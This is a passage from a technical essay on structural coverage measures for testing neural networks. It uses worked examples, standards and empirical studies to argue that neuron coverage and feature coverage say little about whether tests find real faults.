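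This is a good defence of NLC as a guide for tools that search for new tests, and Kim and colleagues accept that use, apart from the problem of falling scores. It is a much weaker defence of NLC as a measure of completeness, since a developer with a score of 400 can't tell whether that is nearly enough. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a variance that has stopped rising is a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the behaviour. But in the one-neuron example, the score stops rising after the first two tests if every later activation lies between −10 and +10, whatever those tests contain.

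Measures with thresholds, by contrast, have a maximum, and their scores cannot fall or depend on the order of the tests, but how meaningful that maximum is depends on the settings. With the same network and the same 10,000 small photographs, Yuan and colleagues found that neuron boundary coverage did not rise above its level for the training data, while the count of top-10 patterns rose by 10,000, the most it could. The two approaches are close, though. Surprise, for example, is continuous and has no upper limit, and surprise coverage turns it into a percentage only after someone picks a limit and a number of buckets.

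The distance between a neuron's highest and lowest outputs avoids some of these difficulties. It needs no threshold, cannot shrink when tests are added and does not depend on their order. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the distance is 20, and it stays 20 after later tests produce +5 and −5. Kim and colleagues mention measures of volume, which extend this idea to many neurons, as a possible alternative, but expect them to be hard to compute and to express as a percentage. A percentage requires deciding how large the range or volume should be, which is another threshold. Testers can base that size on the training data, as k-multisection coverage does, but this assumes that the data show how far a neuron's outputs should extend.

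### What testers are told to use

Official guidance has included only measures with thresholds. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), on testing AI systems, lists six: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. A technical report describes the state of the art and is not a full international standard.

The report separates *neuron coverage* from *threshold coverage*, which Pei and colleagues treated as one measure. In the report, neuron coverage always means an output above zero, and threshold coverage means an output above a chosen value between 0 and 1. *Sign change coverage* requires each neuron to be positive in one test and negative in another, with zero counted as negative. This fills a gap in neuron coverage, which never requires a test in which a neuron is inactive. *Value change coverage* requires a neuron's outputs to differ by more than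 a chosen amount.

ISO/IEC's definition of sign-sign coverage differs from the original by Sun and colleagues. The original requires that the other neurons in the earlier layer don't switch, whereas ISO/IEC requires this of the other neurons in the later layer. In the worked example with A, B, C and D, another neuron in D's layer also switched, so the two tests cover the pair under the original definition but not under ISO/IEC's. Two teams could therefore correctly report different sign-sign coverage for the same tests.

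A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), has a clause on specialist coverage measures. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) requires candidates for the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's AI exam to learn a different selection. The version released in April 2026 includes neuron coverage with a threshold, k-multisection coverage and neuron boundary coverage, but leaves out the sign-based measures.

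Its definition of boundary coverage is also looser than DeepGauge's, because a neuron counts as covered once its output has gone either above or below the training range. The neuron in the first example, with an output of 9.5 against a training maximum of 8, would score 1/1 instead of 1/2. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues say the three measures may be helpful, but warn that structural coverage does not guarantee that a model will cope with real-world variation.

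## How full coverage of one kind can leave the other incomplete

A system can reach 100% structural coverage and still fail in normal use. A made-up network, small enough to check by hand, shows how.

Imagine an alarm for a machine whose speed, x, runs from 0 to 10. The alarm must sound when the machine is too slow (up to 2), too fast (8 or more), or near a speed at which it vibrates dangerously (5.5 to 6). The network that controls the alarm has two hidden neurons, meaning neurons between the input and the output:

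h₁ = max(0, x − 5)

h₂ = max(0, 5 − x)

The alarm sounds when h₁ + h₂ is at least 3. This sum is the distance between x and 5, so the alarm works at low and high speeds but does not sound between 5.5 and 6. The network did not learn to detect the dangerous vibration there, perhaps because the machine never ran at those speeds while engineers were recording the training data. Below, neuron coverage counts only the hidden neurons, with a threshold of 0.

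### Every neuron but two uses out of five

The requirement divides the machine's speeds into five bands, and one test in each band gives these results:

| Speed | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ | Alarm | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | sounds | sounds |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | silent |
| 5.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | silent | sounds |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | silent | silent |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 | sounds | sounds |

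The tests at 1 and 9 pass, and together they activate both neurons. Neuron coverage is therefore 100%, but usage coverage is 40% because the tests cover only two of the five bands. The test at 5.7 exposes the fault but doesn't increase neuron coverage. If testers picked speeds at random, with every speed equally likely, they would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of trying the dangerous band, but neuron coverage would usually reach 100% after the first few.

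The tests at 1 and 9 give the same result on a network that has no fault. Three more neurons are enough to repair the alarm:

r₁ = max(0, x − 5.4), r₂ = max(0, x − 5.74), r₃ = max(0, x − 6.08)

The repaired alarm sounds when h₁ + h₂ + 25r₁ − 50r₂ + 25r₃ is at least 3, which happens in exactly the three required bands. The tests at 1 and 9 still pass and activate every neuron. All three new neurons are active at a speed of 9, where their contributions cancel out (90 − 163 + 73 = 0). Both networks pass these two tests with full neuron coverage, so the two tests alone cannot distinguish the correct network from the faulty one.

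A finer measure may or may not help. Suppose that the training data covered speeds from 0 to 10, apart from the missing band, so that both h₁ and h₂ ranged from 0 to 5. With five sections per neuron, eight tests at speeds of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5 achieve full k-multisection coverage, and all eight pass. With ten sections, h₁ falls in the section from 0.5 to 1 only at speeds from 5.5 to 6, so full coverage requires a test that exposes the fault. The finer division works here because the network has only one input and h₁ measures it directly, so dividing the neuron's output finely also divides the input finely. In an image classifier, a neuron's output depends on many pixels, and very different pictures can produce the same value.

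Usage coverage does better here only because someone knew about the vibration and listed it. A tester who divided the speeds into slow, normal and fast could reach 100% with tests at 1, 4 and 9 but would also miss the fault.

### Every use but two neurons out of three

Neuron coverage can also reveal something that a list of uses misses. Add a third neuron to the original network,

h₃ = max(0, x − 9.9),

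and give it an outgoing weight of −100, so that the alarm sounds when h₁ + h₂ − 100h₃ is at least 3. Training might produce such a neuron if a few readings near 10 had the wrong label. Nothing changes at speeds up to 9.9. Above that, the total falls so steeply that the alarm goes silent at about 9.92, and at full speed the total is 5 − 10 = −5.

The tests at 1, 4, 7 and 9 pass on this network, and the test at 5.7 fails as before. The tests now cover all five bands, so usage coverage is 100%, but none reveals the silent alarm near full speed. The test at 9 counts for the whole band from 8 to 10, even though the network's behavior changes within that band.

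But neuron coverage is only 67%, because h₃ has not activated. Its formula shows that it activates at speeds above 9.9, and a test at 9.95 fails. Usage coverage doesn't single out these speeds, though a tester who routinely tried both ends of each band would also find the fault, at a speed of 10.

A test can activate h₃ without revealing the fault. At a speed of 9.91, h₃ is 0.01 and the total is 4.91 − 1 = 3.91, so the alarm sounds as it should. That test brings neuron coverage to 100%. About a fifth of the speeds that activate h₃ would leave the fault undiscovered in this way.

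An inactive neuron is therefore more useful as a clue to missing tests than as an item to cover. *Structural Testing*, a textbook chapter on ordinary software, recommends a similar approach, saying that in practice testers ask less whether they have finished than what further tests the uncovered items suggest. *Test Coverage*, a short article on the same subject, quotes the software tester Brian Marick's warning that if coverage reveals one weakness in a test suite, the suite probably has others that coverage can't detect. On this view, a tester who finds h₃ inactive should try several high speeds and ask why the suite had so few of them.

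That is easy when the tester can see from a neuron's formula which speeds activate it. In a large network, a deep neuron depends on thousands of others, and the tester may know only its position in a layer. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl question what it means for a neuron to be uncovered and what a tester should do about it. A search like DeepXplore's may find an input that activates the neuron, but someone still has to decide whether that input could occur in use and what the right output would be.

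### The same function with a different score

Neuron coverage also depends on how developers build a network, even when its behaviour stays the same. In the original two-neuron alarm, replace h₁ with nine identical copies and give each an outgoing weight of 1/9. The nine contributions add up to what h₁ contributed alone, so the alarm is the same at every speed. The coverage is not:

| Hidden neurons | Test at 1 | Test at 9 | Both tests |
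|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Nine copies of h₁, and h₂ | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| h₁, h₂ and max(0, x − 11) | 33% | 33% | 67% |

With the copies, a single test at 9 scores 90% instead of 50%, although it checks exactly the same thing.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) introduced neuron copying in *Net2Net* so that developers could avoid training a larger network from scratch. Their example also has two hidden ReLU neurons. They copy one of them, keep its incoming weights and give each copy half of its outgoing weight, so the wider network starts with everything the smaller one had learned. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) restates the general rule, which is to divide the outgoing weight by the number of copies. Chen and colleagues usually add a little noise so that the copies can develop differently in later training. They can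 also make a network deeper by inserting a layer that repeats the outputs of the layer before it. If the tests have activated a larger share of the neurons in the repeated layer than in the whole network, overall coverage rises without any new test.

The choice of activation function has a similar effect. Byun and colleagues compare networks built with the *sigmoid* function, whose output is between 0 and 1, and the *hyperbolic tangent* (tanh), whose output is between −1 and 1. At a threshold of 0, a single input brings a mostly sigmoid network close to 100% coverage, while a tanh network scores much lower. Byun and colleagues point out that this gap need not mean that one network is better or more thoroughly tested. The two networks can even compute the same function, because tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1. A developer can therefore replace hidden tanh neurons with sigmoid neurons and adjust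 the weights and constants so that the network's outputs stay the same.

The last row of the table shows a neuron that no permitted input can activate, because it needs a speed above 11. This neuron limits coverage to 67%. Deleting it would raise the score to 100% without changing the alarm. Unreachable branches limit the branch coverage of ordinary programs in the same way.

### Is it a defect that structure matters?

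Some dependence on structure is deliberate. One of Weyuker's axioms for test adequacy requires that a test suite can be adequate for one program but inadequate for another that computes the same function. She reasoned that a criterion based on the program should reflect how the program is implemented. Two programmers can solve the same problem in different ways, and each way allows different mistakes.

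This is a reasonable defence when the structures differ in substance, but it does not justify a jump from 50% to 90% for nine copies of one neuron. Weyuker also considered an axiom that programs which do the same computation in nearly the same way should need the same tests. She left it out because it was unclear how to define "nearly the same", and statement, branch and path coverage all violate it.

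The effect can be large in real software. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, studied the demanding criterion used for critical flight software. One of their examples is an output that should be true when (a or b) and c is true. A programmer can write this as a single decision or calculate "a or b" in a separate step. Four tests satisfy the criterion for the two-step version:

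| a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false |
| true | true | true | true |

If "a or b" is a mistake for "a and b", these tests cannot reveal it, because the correct formula would give the same four outputs. In the first two tests, c is false, so the result of the earlier step doesn't affect the output. The suite fails the criterion for the one-step version, because the criterion then requires tests where a and b each change the final output, and such tests would expose the mistake.

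Rajan and colleagues then generated tests for versions of six aviation systems that had many small steps. When they ran the tests on equivalent versions with the steps combined, coverage fell by an average of 29.5%. In one case, a suite with 100% coverage of the small-step version reached only 13.6% on the combined version.

In a larger follow-up, *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) studied how this affects fault finding by planting hundreds to thousands of small faults in four aviation systems. On the versions with combined steps, the suites generated from the many-step versions found 18% to 99% fewer faults than suites generated from the combined versions themselves. The suites from the combined versions also had between 2.25 and nearly 17 times as many tests, so some of their advantage may come from size alone. Gay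 and colleagues warn that developers can save money by restructuring a program to make the criterion easier to satisfy.

These results are a reason not to compare coverage percentages across structures, but they don't show that structural coverage is useless. As a remedy, Gay and colleagues recommend measuring coverage on the version with the steps combined. Neural networks have no equally obvious standard form. A developer could merge exact copies of a neuron, but training can also produce neurons that are nearly alike, and testers would have to decide how similar two neurons must be to count as one. Until they do, a rule such as "at least 80% neuron coverage" sets a different standard for each network, and a supplier can meet it by copying the right neurons.

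None of these changes to a network affect usage coverage, because the inputs and outputs stay the same. Testers can still inflate it by splitting the uses they have tested into many small items. But customers and regulators can read a list of uses and object to the splitting, which is much harder with a list of neurons.

### What the network never learned

The five speed bands come from the machine, so they stay the same when developers retrain the network. The tests at 1, 4, 5.7, 7 and 9 are still a sensible suite, but developers must run them again because the new weights may fail tests that the old ones passed. The list of neurons, however, is specific to one trained network. Byun and colleagues note that developers may retrain a model daily, or hundreds of times while tuning its settings, and that small changes to its weights can greatly change the measured coverage. Earlier coverage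 results may then be worthless. Keeping neuron coverage up to date therefore takes a lot of work, but there is a reason to measure it again after retraining, since the network may have acquired a new neuron like h₃.

Developers also can't decide in advance what each neuron will respond to. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) makes this point and concludes that coverage of internal structure is less likely to bring direct benefits, though it regards work on structure and work on the input data as complementary. A tester can list "dangerous vibration" as a use before anyone trains a network. If training then produces no neuron that helps to detect the vibration, neuron coverage won't show the gap, because it has no item for the missing neuron.

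The same thing happens when a programmer forgets to write some code. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) describes a program that calls a function whose result can be success, a recoverable error or a fatal error. The program handles the fatal error in one branch and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for success and one for the fatal error, give 100% coverage. A test of the recoverable error exposes the bug but looks redundant because it adds no coverage. Similarly, the test at 5.7 exposes the alarm's bug without adding neuron coverage, so a tester who kept only the tests that raised neuron coverage would discard it.

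A tester can find such an omission from a list of uses only if the list's source includes the missing item. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in the code, the design and the requirements. If the requirement includes speeds from 5.5 to 6 and the network fails there, a tester working from it can find the fault. If the requirement omits those speeds, a list of uses based on it will omit them too, and both kinds of coverage can reach 100%.

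The test data can also have the same gaps as the training data. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that high neuron coverage implies the tests cover many of the features a network learned in training, but they ask whether it might just mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. In the alarm example, suppose that engineers record the machine for a month in which it never runs between 5.5 and 6, then split the recordings at random into training and test data. The network gets every test right and every neuron activates. Another month of similar recordings would give the same result.

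The oracle can have the same gap. If testers compare several networks trained on the same month of recordings, all of them could stay silent at a speed of 5.7, and the comparison would show no problem even if a test included that speed.

A usage list can have the same gap if testers build it by grouping those same recordings. It would have no entry for speeds between 5.5 and 6, so the test data could cover every entry without including those speeds. Finding the missing alarm requires information from outside the recordings, such as the manufacturer's calculation of the speeds at which the machine vibrates.

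## What activating a neuron shows

An inactive neuron can be a useful clue to a missing test, as it was in the alarm example. To treat neuron coverage as a measure of how well tests have prepared a system for the real world, someone has to defend a longer argument:

1. Each neuron stands for something the network has learned.
2. Activating the neuron once exercises that thing.
3. Test suites that activate more neurons find more faults.
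4. Those faults are the ones that real use will bring out.

The claims about what neurons stand for and what one activation exercises are supposed to explain why tests with higher coverage would find more faults. Pei and colleagues reason this way when they write that separate features "intuitively" explain why neuron coverage is a good measure. If the explanation is wrong, tests with higher coverage might still find more faults for some other reason, but only experiments can show whether they do. A supplier who reports 90% coverage for a new network usually has no such experiment on it, and so relies on the explanation.

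### Does each neuron stand for something?

There was already evidence against Pei and colleagues' view that each neuron detects its own feature. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. Such a mixture is a *direction* in the space with one axis per neuron. For example, if two neurons output 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

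Szegedy and colleagues took several neurons in a digit classifier and, from images not used in training, collected those that activated each neuron most. The images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke. They then did the same for random directions in the space of activations and found groups that looked just as coherent, such as digits with a loop at the lower left. A photograph classifier gave similar results. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space, and that single neurons are no better than random directions for finding it. If that is right, the neurons are one of infinitely many equally good sets of directions, and tests that cover them may leave the other sets uncovered.

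The evidence is fairly weak, though. Szegedy and colleagues judged the groups by eye, and people who look for a resemblance among ten images will often find one. They also looked only at the images with the highest values, and acknowledged that this does not explain what happens for other inputs. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later, conflicting work, which found that some neurons respond to specific concepts and that single neurons match meaningful concepts better than random directions do. A plausible reason is that the network applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, so the neurons' own axes play a role in the network's arithmetic that other directions don't.

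Even so, a neuron can be more meaningful than a random direction and still respond to several things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes computer-generated images that show what activates particular neurons. In the last layer of a photograph classifier, one neuron stood for "restaurant" and another for "ostrich", because training assigns each neuron in that layer a class. Neurons in the fully connected layers before it tended to respond to a variety of concepts, and one generated image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. Pei and colleagues left such layers out of their 100% coverage figures for image networks.

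Therefore, only some neurons stand for one thing, but neuron coverage counts all neurons equally.

### Several features in one neuron

Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses a possible cause called *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than a layer has independent directions, so the features have to share neurons.

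Imagine a layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, that has to represent dogs, bathtubs and bicycles. The next layer detects a dog when h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5, a bathtub when h₂ − h₁ is above 0.5, and a bicycle when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.2:

| Picture | h₁ | h₂ | What the next layer detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | dog |
| Bathtub | 0 | 1 | bathtub |
| Bicycle | 0.7 | 0.7 | bicycle |
| Dog in a bathtub | 1 | 1 | bicycle |

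Two neurons can represent dogs, bathtubs and bicycles, as long as dogs and bathtubs rarely appear together. When they do, their activations add up to a pattern that the network wrongly treats as a bicycle.

With a threshold of 0.5, a single picture of a bicycle gives 100% neuron coverage. So does a pair of pictures, one of a dog and one of a bathtub. Neither test suite includes the picture of a dog in a bathtub, which is the only one in the table that the network gets wrong.

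### Counting features instead of neurons

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes measures that count other units, including filters, combinations of neurons within a layer, and paths through several layers. These measures are all still based on neurons. If a network's features are directions, testers could instead try to find those directions and count how many the tests activate.

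The main tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a mixture of a few directions from a long list. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give its usual form:

z = ReLU(xW) and x̂ = zWᵀ.

Here x is the list of activations and W holds the directions, of which there are many more than there are neurons in the layer. The entries of z measure how strongly each direction, or *feature*, is present, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training adjusts W to minimise

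(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the entries of z).

The first part keeps the copy accurate, the second pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what those texts have in common.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Qwen language models, limits the number of active features more directly by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest. In one small model, each layer has 2,048 activations, and its autoencoder has about 32,000 features.

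In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder could have three directions of length 1: (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for bathtubs and (0.71, 0.71) for bicycles. A picture of a bicycle scores 0.7 for dog, 0.7 for bathtub and 0.99 for bicycle. If the autoencoder keeps only the largest score, only "bicycle" remains. Full coverage of these three features then requires at least three tests, which is an improvement on neuron coverage. But the dog in the bathtub scores 1, 1 and 1.41, so it also counts as a test of "bicycle". The features describe what the network represents, which can differ from what the picture shows.

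### Test coverage over sparse features

At least two projects have measured how much of such a list existing tests cover. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) ran ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, through Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and measured how strongly each feature responded compared with the average feature. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 features, about 1% of the list. The missed features included some labelled as the assistant explaining its own limits or why it needs more information.

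Every benchmark but one missed at least 30% of the features. Some of these gaps don't matter, because a mathematics benchmark, for example, doesn't need to cover cooking. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge which features were relevant to each benchmark, the share ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%.

Some of the gaps found by measuring coverage of sparse features are easy to confirm without looking inside a network. In SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, compilation and computer security were among the least covered features. SWE-Bench draws on twelve software projects, and none of them is a compiler or a security project. This is good evidence that coverage of sparse features can reveal what a test suite lacks. A person checking the benchmark against a list of uses could have found the same gap, but only if they had thought to include compilers.

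*Qwen-Scope* counts the features that are active at the end of each question. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, activated 63% of the features that GSM8K's school-level math problems activated, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's, so MATH activated about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K. The Qwen Team suggests that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss. That may be true for ranking models, but neither benchmark would then test the other 37% of GSM8K's features.

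The Qwen Team also tested whether features could predict how many of a benchmark's questions are redundant. For 17 benchmarks, they measured how quickly a growing random sample of questions reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of 26 versions of a model. They compared this with a score based on how quickly the sample covered the benchmark's features and how many features each question contributed. The two measures ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. This result doesn't show whether higher feature coverage finds more faults, because two benchmarks can rank models identically while exposing different mistakes.

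Li, Wu and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.95, between the share of task-relevant features that a training set activates and the trained model's performance. When they used this measure to choose which examples to add, they needed only 2,000 generated examples to match a rival method that used 300,000. This suggests the features capture something important about data. They may not be as useful for judging tests, since an example can teach a model something without being likely to expose an error.

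Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Activating a feature does not show that the model is competent at what the feature represents, so they measure competence with the benchmark's scores. The list also omits any concept the model does not represent, just as the faulty alarm had no neuron for the dangerous vibration.

Researchers also disagree about whether sparse features are the right unit. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that there is no known set of correct features to compare them with. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes that a good list of features should be complete and free of duplicates, that each feature should have one meaning and activate on at least some inputs, and that few features should be active on any one input. It found hidden duplicates and features with more than one meaning. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites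 a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. It also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained ones on three common tests, including how well a language model could describe them.

Bohacek and colleagues found broadly similar themes when they repeated their analysis with an autoencoder from another model, but the individual features did not match one to one. The results are stable enough for finding gaps, but not for a rule such as "at least 90% feature coverage", because two testers who train their own autoencoders could get different scores for the same tests on the same network. The list of neurons, by contrast, stays the same until someone changes the network.

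### Is one activation enough?

Suppose a neuron responds only to stop signs. One clear photograph of a stop sign activates it, but the network may still fail on a stop sign covered in snow. One activation would test what the neuron has learned only if the network performed similarly well on other inputs that activate the neuron in a similar way.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported a preliminary exploration of the finely divided space that coverage criteria define. They found adversarial examples throughout it, while natural inputs were very sparse. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises their argument as being that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural inputs that the network gets wrong.

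An example with two neurons shows how a criterion can be too coarse. Suppose that both neurons produced outputs from 0 to 10 in training, that testers divide each range into five sections, and that the network answers "stop sign" when h₁ is greater than h₂:

| Picture | h₁ | h₂ | Section covered for each neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4 to 6 | stop sign |
| Same picture, slightly altered | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4 to 6 | speed limit |

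The altered picture exposes an error but covers nothing new. Ten sections per neuron would separate these two pictures, but not outputs of 5.2 and 5.1 from outputs of 5.1 and 5.2, which also lead to different answers. However narrow the sections are, some will still group together outputs that lead to different answers.

Altered pictures of this kind are easy to make. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example", found one close to every image they tried, for every network they tested. In one experiment, random noise made images of digits barely readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A correct answer on one image is therefore very little evidence that the network will be right on deliberately altered images close to it, even when they activate the neurons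 in much the same way.

For natural inputs, there are too many combinations. With 20 neurons and five sections each, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, ways to choose one section per neuron. A test set of 10,000 images can include at most one in 9.5 billion of them, and nearly every image may have its own combination. If the network gets 100 of the images wrong, each of those may have a combination that no other image shares. An untried combination is then no sign that a new image will expose an error, because almost every new image has one. DeepGauge's top-k patterns had much the same drawback.

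Testers can avoid having to cover all 95 trillion combinations by counting each neuron's sections separately, as k-multisection coverage does. The 20 neurons then have only 100 sections in total, and five tests could in principle cover them all, though those tests would try only five of the combinations.

The ease of making adversarial examples matters mainly when someone may attack the system, since cameras rarely produce such precisely chosen changes by accident. The sparseness of natural inputs matters more to anyone who wants to know how a system will do in ordinary use. Li, Ma and colleagues also suspected that high-coverage tests had found errors because their makers were searching for adversarial inputs, so those errors may not show that coverage itself finds faults.

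### Uniform behaviour within an item

A defender of neuron coverage can reply that no coverage criterion guarantees uniform behaviour within an item. Statement coverage does not, as the example of dividing 100 by x showed, and Kim and colleagues do not include uniform behaviour among the properties a coverage criterion needs.

This is a good answer to anyone who says neuron coverage isn't a proper coverage criterion. It doesn't help the argument about real use, because giving it means conceding that one activation may reveal little about the next. Usage coverage has the same weakness, since the autopilots passed hard driving tests and failed easier ones of the same type.

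How much one test reveals about a group of inputs depends on how alike those inputs behave. A second 2019 paper, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues), gives two reasons why structural coverage works for ordinary programs. Inputs that run the same part of a program tend to all fail or all succeed, so testers can skip repeats. High coverage also forces the tests to be diverse enough to reach unusual cases. Li, Cao and colleagues saw no obvious structure in a network that would make inputs behave alike, as a program's branches do.

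They expressed the value of grouping inputs with a standard formula from statistics:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages.

Suppose a network is right 80% of the time, which gives a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A tester uses activations to divide the inputs into two equal groups. If accuracy is 100% in one group and 60% in the other, the average variance within groups is 0.12, so testing equal numbers of inputs from each group takes 25% fewer tests than random sampling to reach the same precision. If accuracy is 80% in both groups, the division doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. One test per group is enough only when every input in a group gives the same result.

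Li, Cao and colleagues used this idea to estimate accuracy in real use when labels are expensive. Their method chooses a small sample whose activations in the last hidden layer are distributed like those of all the inputs collected from use. It needed only about half as many labelled inputs as random sampling for the same precision. Activations therefore contain information about where a network is likely to be right. Unlike neuron coverage, the method takes into account how often different activations occur in use.

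Program statements have two further advantages over neurons as items to cover. A programmer can read "100 divided by x" and see that 0 needs a separate test, but nobody can read most neurons this way. A statement that has not run is also a definite gap in the tests.

ReLU neurons share the second advantage when the threshold is 0. As long as a neuron's output is 0, the next layer multiplies its outgoing weights by 0, so a mistake in those weights has no effect. The neuron that silenced the alarm near full speed was an example. But at a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with a scaled output of 0.6 in every test counts as uncovered, even though it may have influenced every answer. The analogy with program statements therefore works best at a threshold of 0, where coverage also rises fastest.

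## Whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults

Even if most neurons have no clear meaning, test suites that activate more of them might still catch more of a network's mistakes. Since 2019, researchers have checked this directly, mostly on image classifiers and driving networks far smaller than today's large language models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments answer different questions:

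- Does coverage rise when testers add inputs that the network gets wrong?
- Among test suites of the same size, do those with higher coverage contain more mistakes?
- Does trying to raise coverage help a search to find mistakes?
- Does training a network on the inputs found this way improve it?

In most of these experiments, a "fault" is a wrong answer. Most of the wrong answers come from adversarial examples, because a good classifier makes few mistakes on natural inputs.

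### Larger suites score higher

Early support for the finer coverage measures came from experiments that added adversarial examples to a standard test set and showed that coverage rose. Ma and colleagues did this for DeepGauge, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo did it for surprise coverage. But adding the examples also made the test set larger, and extra inputs of any kind can raise coverage.

Imagine a network that gets 5% of its inputs wrong. It has 1,000 neurons, and each activates on a random 1% of inputs, whether or not the answer is right:

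| Inputs in the suite | Expected neuron coverage | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 5 |
| 200 | 87% | 10 |
| 400 | 98% | 20 |

Neuron coverage and the number of mistakes found both rise as a test suite grows, although they are otherwise unrelated. They would therefore correlate strongly across suites of different sizes, but not among suites of exactly 100 inputs.

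In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary inputs can raise coverage as much as adversarial ones. They gave a classifier 5,000 small photographs and measured k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. The increase from adversarial examples is therefore not enough to show that the measure detects faulty inputs.

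Noisy copies of a few photographs can raise neuron coverage more than many different photographs do. Yuan and colleagues made 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. In one network, these copies raised coverage 4.54 percentage points above its level for the training data, while 10,000 different photographs raised it 2.15 points.

Yuan and colleagues also compared inputs the network got right with inputs it got wrong. They altered training images so that the network misclassified more than 98% of them, then measured how much these images added to the coverage of the training data. Plain neuron coverage rose by 0.90 or 1.43 points, depending on the attack method, compared with 2.15 points for ordinary test images. The smaller rise makes some sense, since an altered picture of a cat still has most of the original's features.

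Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts neurons pushed above their training range, did much better. It rose by 2.73 or 23.22 points for the altered images and not at all for the ordinary ones. But when Yuan and colleagues altered 1,000 test images without changing the network's answers, one of the two attacks still raised coverage by 2.30 points, so the measure had apparently been responding to the alteration rather than the mistake. With the other attack, these harmless changes had no effect on coverage.

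### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues compared suites with the same number of inputs to remove the effect of size. They used nine combinations of network and data: six image classifiers, two driving networks and a speech recogniser. For each combination and each method of attack, they built 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, with a random share of adversarial examples in each. They calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial examples. The correlation is 1 if both measures give the suites the same order, −1 if they give opposite orders, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues described a correlation of 0.4 or more as at least moderate.

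| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Cases at 0.4 or above, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Top-3 coverage | −0.98 | 0.53 | 2 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 1,000 | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.67 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | −0.25 | 0.99 | 13 |

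The results were much the same using the share of wrong answers instead of the share of adversarial examples, and with suites of 100 or 500 inputs. Plain neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation. The extreme negative correlations came from the driving networks, where the attacks only blocked part of the picture or changed the lighting. Replacing real road images with these altered ones lowered coverage, probably because the real images vary more.

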